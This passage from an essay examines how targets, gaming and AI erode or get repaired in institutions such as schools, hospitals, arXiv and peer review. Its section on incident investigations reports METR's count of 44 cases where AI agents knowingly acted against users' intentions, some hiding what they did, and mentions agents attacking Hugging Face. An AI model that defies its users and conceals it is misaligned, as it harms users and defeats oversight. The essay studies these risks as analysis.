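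The retest shows that a gamed measure can still contain real information, and that an institution can separate that information from the effects of gaming if it checks. But cheating made it harder for schools to find children who needed help, which is partly what tests are for. A child whose teacher corrected her answers would have looked as though she needed none.

Other evidence from American schools is more favourable to targets. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required every state to test pupils regularly and act against schools that fell short. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared states that already had such systems with states where they were new. By 2007 the law had raised the mathematics scores of nine- and ten-year-olds by 0.23 standard deviations. Older children also improved, particularly those from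 groups that had been doing badly. Reading scores did not rise.

Teachers are very unlikely to have produced these gains by altering answers or drilling pupils for a particular test, because Dee and Jacob used the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which only a sample of pupils takes and which has no consequences for their teachers. The gains also don't fit the idea that pressure on a measure always corrupts what it measures, which is how people often read Campbell's law.

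The effect on everything else is less clear. In a 2007 survey by the Center on Education Policy, 62 per cent of school districts said they had increased the time primary schools spent on English or mathematics since the law passed, and 44 per cent said they had cut time from other subjects or activities. Art and science were in the same position as the advisory work at the imaginary food-safety agency. A better mathematics score may have been worth the loss, but the law's own figures did not measure the loss.

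### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the government graded hospital trusts in England's National Health Service mainly on a few targets, published the results, and put managers of the worst performers at risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters*, by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), reports that about a third of ambulance services had adjusted their records so that more responses appeared to meet an eight-minute limit. It also reports that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit for emergency departments began only when the patient came in.

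Official figures for 2004–05 showed about 96 per cent of emergency patients spending less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed by a regulator said that they had. Faulty memory alone is unlikely to explain such a large error in one direction.

In the gravest known case, Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for first-appointment waiting times partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. A consultant there told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

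But Carol Propper and colleagues found that long waits for planned treatment did fall in England relative to Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the same regime of targets and threats. In a later study, they found little evidence that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely watched work or by discharging patients in worse health.

The four-hour limit also seems to have saved lives. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that it shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their deaths in the following month by about 14 per cent. Hospitals spent more on these patients and admitted more of them. The target was crude, but it pushed staff to make decisions sooner, which evidently helped many patients. Overall, the health service became better able to do its work during these years, although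 its budget was also growing quickly and some patients suffered badly because of what the targets left out.

### Measuring what an institution can do

English hospitals and American mathematics teaching improved under heavy pressure to meet targets, which suggests that optimising a measure need not erode the institution that uses it. Facebook's ranking, the pricing programs and the Chicago teachers all pursued objectives that somebody had set or rewarded, so hidden aims are not needed to explain any of the harm. These cases fit Christiano's account of measurable targets better than his account of influence-seeking. Competition made matters worse where political parties copied attacks that worked or landlords followed the same adviser.

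These cases support a narrower claim, that side effects are most dangerous where nobody who controls the objective has reason to measure them. Chicago's school authorities wanted to know whether the test scores were real, so they paid for a retest. Facebook's staff measured the damage to political debate, but the company judged the ranking mainly by interactions. Drivers have good reason to care about petrol margins but no control over how the pricing software sets them.

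Almost all the studies measured effects on individuals or prices, and few measured an institution's capacity to do its job. The National Assessment comes closest, because it tests a sample of students on what schools are meant to teach, and nobody is rewarded for raising the scores. Similar measures could be developed for other institutions. For a market, economists could record how quickly a fall in costs reaches customers, and how long a new company can undercut its rivals before their responses make doing so unprofitable. For the local press, researchers could pick council decisions at random and check whether a resident who read the local news would have learned of them. For political parties, they could compare what candidates post online with how they later vote.

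Researchers would also need to experiment on whole communities at once, because experiments on single users cannot show how parties and newspapers adapt. A platform could change its ranking for everyone in half of a country's towns a year before local elections and compare the two halves. If candidates in the changed towns posted fewer attacks and their voters knew more about what the council had done, the old ranking had been harming local democracy. If only the posts changed, it had mostly been making people angry.

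## Whether institutions can notice and repair the damage

Even if a platform's ranking is harming local democracy, the harm threatens society only if it builds up faster than people repair it. Whether the damage levels off can depend on whether the damaged institution has to repair itself. Suppose an institution's capacity to do its work starts at 100, and each year it loses 5 per cent of its remaining capacity. If an outside body restores a fixed 2 points every year, capacity settles at 40, where the yearly loss is also 2 points. If the institution's own staff do the repairs, they may restore only 2 per cent of the remaining capacity each year. Capacity then shrinks by 3 per cent a year, halves in about 23 years and keeps falling.

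| Years | Capacity with fixed repair | Capacity with proportional repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 76 | 74 |
| 20 | 62 | 54 |
| 50 | 45 | 22 |
| 100 | 40 | 5 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. After ten years the two institutions differ by only 2 points, too little for most measures of a court or a newspaper to detect. The repairs differ much more by then, at 2 points a year in one institution and about 1.5 in the other. Measuring the repairs would therefore be a better way to tell which decline is happening.

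Repair can also grow with the damage, as when a scandal leads to reform. If people restore a fifth of the missing capacity every year, capacity settles at 80. If they notice only half of what is missing, and so restore a tenth, it settles at 67. The dispute is therefore over whether erosion prompts more repair, has no effect on repair or weakens the means of doing it.

Real decline may be less smooth. *Three Models of Institutional Incongruity* (Bednar, Faguet and Page, 2025) describes political systems as robust yet fragile, since they absorb shocks for a long time and then sometimes collapse suddenly. Attempts at repair can also do damage. Rwanda's government made English the official language with the stated aim of improving education, but it didn't train French-speaking teachers for the change, and children's attainment fell sharply. According to the account the paper cites, the leaders'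 real motive was to weaken the French-speaking elite.

### How institutions decay from within

Repair usually depends on people who care whether the institution does its job. *How institutions decay* (Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek, 2024) argues that people can stop caring even without a budget cut or other outside shock. It draws on goal-framing theory, which holds that one of three aims dominates a person's attention at any moment: feeling good now, gaining money or status, or doing the right thing. The wish to do the right thing is the weakest of the three and gives way to the others unless something keeps supporting it.

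Much of the support comes from colleagues. In a study that asked senior Indonesian civil servants about imagined situations, they were much less inclined to accept a bribe if they knew a colleague or superior had refused one. Bad examples spread in the same way. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, people at NASA had gradually come to treat larger risks as normal.

The early stages of decay are hard to see. Herzog and colleagues call an institution strong only if its members have more motivation to follow the rules than they need, and decay uses up this surplus first. For example, an inspector who would once have refused a bribe of £10,000 might now refuse £1,000 but accept £5,000. Her record stays clean until someone offers her a bribe she would accept.

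Institutions that serve values such as justice may be especially fragile because they rely most on the weakest motive. Fairness is so hard to measure that a court can't easily pay a judge for each fair decision, as a factory can pay for each sound part it receives. Adding incentives may make things worse. In a study of Dutch auditors, those whose firms based promotion on revenue were more likely to accept risky clients, against professional standards, than those whose firms promoted by seniority. Incentives don't always have this effect, as the English waiting-time targets showed, and Herzog and colleagues accept that strong norms can survive alongside them.

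In theory, the gloomier version of the model is more likely to hold if the people who should raise the alarm are also losing their motivation. A Dutch report on 38 public and semi-public organisations found that internal checks were missing, ineffective or sidelined in almost every case. One director, in office for 19 years, had his housing corporation pay for a Maserati. A whistle-blower had reported irregularities long before the press did, but the regulator did not step in. However, the report was designed to reconstruct cases of decay, so it cannot show how many organisations with equally weak checks stayed healthy or recovered.

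Herzog and colleagues see two ways to prevent decay: strengthen people's wish to do the right thing, or make it profitable or pleasant to do so. Automation might also help, since software does not get bored or envious of other people's bonuses, but it would remove the people whose example keeps their colleagues honest. Christiano's "immune systems" would also fail if the automated inspectors had aims of their own.

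### What would make a loss permanent

A long decline need not be permanent. In the model with proportional repair, raising the repair rate from 2 to 7 per cent would turn the yearly loss into growth of 2 per cent. An institution that had fallen to 50 would then return to 100 in 35 years.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. They could still be healthy and rich. Handing decisions to machines doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they can still challenge those decisions, change the machines' objectives or replace the machines. A failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

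History gives some reason to hope that damaged institutions can be repaired. Spaniards lived under Franco's dictatorship for almost forty years, and they elected a parliament within two years of his death. But the dictatorship had always needed Spanish workers, soldiers and officials, and Franco was going to die eventually. A state whose machines did most of the work would not depend on its people in this way, and its software could outlast any ruler.

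Whether the damage is permanent therefore depends on whether anyone outside the system could still run things without it and enforce a decision to do so. A city that has a contractual right to replace its payroll software, but never practises working without it, may discover too late that nobody remembers how. Paying staff by hand for one week a year would show the city that it could still replace the software.

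### Science and the rise in submissions

Science is a current test of whether institutions can repair damage, because AI has made papers much easier to write while people still do much of the checking. Researchers share papers before peer review on the website arXiv, where volunteer moderators screen submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

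On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it worked on better tools and rules. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large teams to get round it by taking turns to submit.

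One record month of submissions does not show that the cap failed. The cap affects only people who would otherwise have submitted more than two papers, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. It was also meant to save moderators' time, which the number of submissions does not measure. If the heaviest submitters caused most of the tickets, the moderators' work could have fallen while submissions rose.

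This was at least the third such repair in about a year. In 2025 arXiv had begun rejecting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review because, The Decoder reported, it could not check their quality in depth itself. In 2026 it announced a ban on authors who submitted unchecked AI content, but Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quoted doubts that arXiv could enforce it on such a scale. The site clearly noticed the problem and acted, but it reduced its workload partly by passing the work to journals and conferences, which are also short of reviewers.

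The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to volunteers' spare time, when AI tools can take a researcher from a question to a result in days instead of months. She is right that more papers don't necessarily mean worse science. Erosion would mean readers found it harder to tell which results to trust, and peer review provides better evidence about that than the number of papers does.

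### Tired editors and disobedient reviewers

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 7,000 submissions to *Organization Science*, a journal they help to run. Submissions had risen by 42 per cent since the release of ChatGPT, and nearly all the growth came from papers that a detection program classed as written partly or mostly by AI. Editors rejected 70 per cent of the papers with mostly AI-written abstracts before review, compared with 44 per cent of those with little or no AI writing. Only 3 per cent of the first group received an invitation to revise and resubmit, compared with 12 per cent of the second.

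The filter was therefore still working, though it may have been detecting weaker authors more than the effects of AI. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI writing made no significant difference to the decision. Either way, people had to read the extra papers, and the researchers warn that "the humans are getting tired".

They also found that submissions with AI writing had grown most at business schools that had responded strongly to a well-known journal ranking, though they call their measure of the schools' incentives noisy. If they are right, people are using AI to pursue a proxy that universities chose long ago, and a ban on AI writing would leave that proxy in place.

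More worryingly, AI has also entered peer review, which journals rely on to catch and correct errors. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* puts the share of reviews with some AI involvement at over 30 per cent. Reviews written largely by AI focused more on theory and less on data, where many serious errors lie.

In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran at ICML, a machine learning conference whose submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules. One banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. The rule made little difference to acceptance rates, which were 27.0 per cent under one and 26.5 per cent under the other.

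The equal acceptance rates are evidence about the effect of the rules more than the effect of AI, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser rule admitted a forbidden use. A detector classed only 52 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, and 37 per cent under the looser rule. Such detectors can mistake polished human writing for a machine's, however. Equal acceptance rates also don't show that either group chose the right papers.

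Human reviewing was never very reliable. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. AI could therefore repair peer review as well as damage it. At the ICLR conference in 2025, 27 per cent of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, and blinded judges found the revised reviews more informative. *Fighting Fire with Fire* goes further and proposes making a language model the first reviewer.

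*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) points out that authors who know which checks an AI reviewer makes will write papers that pass them, and may neglect things it does not reward, such as better theory. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that participants in a trial at the AAAI conference rated AI reviews well on technical points but saw them as a complement to human reviews.

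Science shows both erosion and repair. The *Organization Science* editors can still pick out weak papers, but only by working harder, and rules about AI in reviewing are hard to enforce. One promising answer is ICML's requirement that qualified authors review papers. This lets reviewing capacity grow with the number of papers, as in the version of the model where repair rises with the damage, but only if the authors read what they review.

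### Investigating incidents and setting a pace

People repairing science can read the published papers, but when an AI company's systems misbehave, outsiders may have no records to examine unless the company gives them access. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and that some of the agents tried to hide what they had done.

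METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It also suggested retraining models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The inquiry that followed was published about five weeks after OpenAI discovered its agents' role, which is quick for an accident investigation. But it met only part of METR's standard, because the outside investigators could not test the main model and did not examine its training.

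Their access also depended on OpenAI's agreement, whereas aviation authorities can investigate a crash without the airline's consent. A company with more to hide than OpenAI might not invite anyone. An inquiry also can't help much if nobody acts on warnings, and OpenAI's staff had missed several before July.

Slower development would give investigators more time, but companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of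 Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Rivals who agree to hold back a product usually do so to raise prices, so courts have good reason to be suspicious. The suit therefore does not show that competition law is failing, but it illustrates Bednar and colleagues' point that a reform in one area conflicts with rules made for another. A law setting the pace would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other, but a legislature would have to pass it.

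Legislatures can also postpone protections they have already passed. The EU's AI Act was due to regulate high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July delayed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the *National Law Review*. The delay could be a repair, since supporters argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. From 2 December 2026, the same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. Lawmakers acted sooner against a harm that anyone could recognise than against harms that build up over thousands of separate decisions.

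### Seven principles for governing AI agents

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, the sociologist Petter Törnberg (2026) argues that training each agent well will not be enough, because how a group of agents behaves also depends on the rules for their interactions. He draws seven principles from research on human institutions, applies them to scientific publishing by AI agents, and describes how most of them might go wrong.

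| Principle | Use in a journal for AI agents | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing | Careless reviews, collusion |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers through good decisions, and authors can appeal | Editors conform or play to the measure |
| Separate functions | Editors judge whether a claim is sound apart from how important it is | Poor coordination |
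| Independent views | Reviewers use different models and judge before conferring | Different agents share the same errors |
| Criticism and correction | Papers stay open to revision, and replication earns rewards | Pointless or strategic challenges |
| Human direction | People set goals and limits, and agents choose methods | Agents chase measurable progress |
| Adaptation | People compare rules by experiment and revise them | Rules that work alone clash when combined |

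An institution for agents cannot simply copy a human one, because the agents' errors may not be independent. Suppose each of three reviewers has an even chance of missing a flaw. If their errors are unrelated, all three miss it one time in eight. If they are copies of one model that miss the same flaws, all three miss it half the time, and their agreement makes the paper look safer than it is.

Requiring authors to review papers in order to publish would also address the weakness seen at arXiv and the journals, since anyone who submitted ten times as many papers would have to write ten times as many reviews. But an agent can write a plausible, empty review as quickly as a plausible, empty paper. Törnberg therefore suggests reviewing the reviews, though this would also require reviewers.

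So far the principles are proposals. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that puts five of the principles into practice, and he declares this as a competing interest. He reports no results from it. He wants researchers to give matched groups of agents different rules and compare their behaviour, and Vaid's experiments with audit notices and warnings are a small start on that work.

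The principle of human direction is the hardest to test by experiment. An experiment can show whether agents stay within the goals people set but, as Törnberg accepts, not whether those people had any right to set them. Under his principles, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had recorded identities, an independent appeal and a human authority over their aims, but the principles would have done little good on a message board whose importance the people in charge did not recognise.

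### How to tell adaptation from falling behind

People who expect institutions to adapt can point to a good deal of recent evidence. Without waiting for a catastrophe, arXiv changed its rules repeatedly within about a year, ICML tested its policy on real papers, and OpenAI let critics read its agents' reasoning. AI can also make repair easier by finding errors in papers or searching millions of pages of transcripts.

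Those who think institutions are too slow can cite several of the same cases. arXiv introduced its rules after submissions had doubled, reviewers ignored ICML's rules, and OpenAI chose what its critics could see. Whether damage gets repaired seems to depend on who can see it and who suffers from it. arXiv's moderators felt the extra work at once and could change the rules themselves. A taxpayer who receives a wrong but plausible bill may never know it is wrong, and the office that sent it may have little reason to check.

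One useful indicator is how long an effective response takes compared with how quickly the problem grows. At arXiv's recent rate of growth, a problem would be about a fifth larger by the time a rule that takes six months was introduced, and four times as large by the time a law that takes four years was passed. An institution that is adapting should respond faster to each new round, and its earlier fixes should still be working.

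Researchers should also measure repair directly. Journals could plant known errors in a few manuscripts each year, with the authors' consent, and count how many their reviewers catch. Peer review is keeping up if the share caught holds steady while submissions double, but its ability to correct mistakes is eroding if that share falls, even if reviews grow longer and more polished. Courts and tax offices could do the same with test cases, and have staff work some of them without AI to check for the loss of judgement that Šucha predicts.

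For AI companies, the most informative figures would be how many serious incidents outsiders discovered before the company did, how many they could investigate without its permission, and how often the same kind of failure happened again after the company said it had fixed it.
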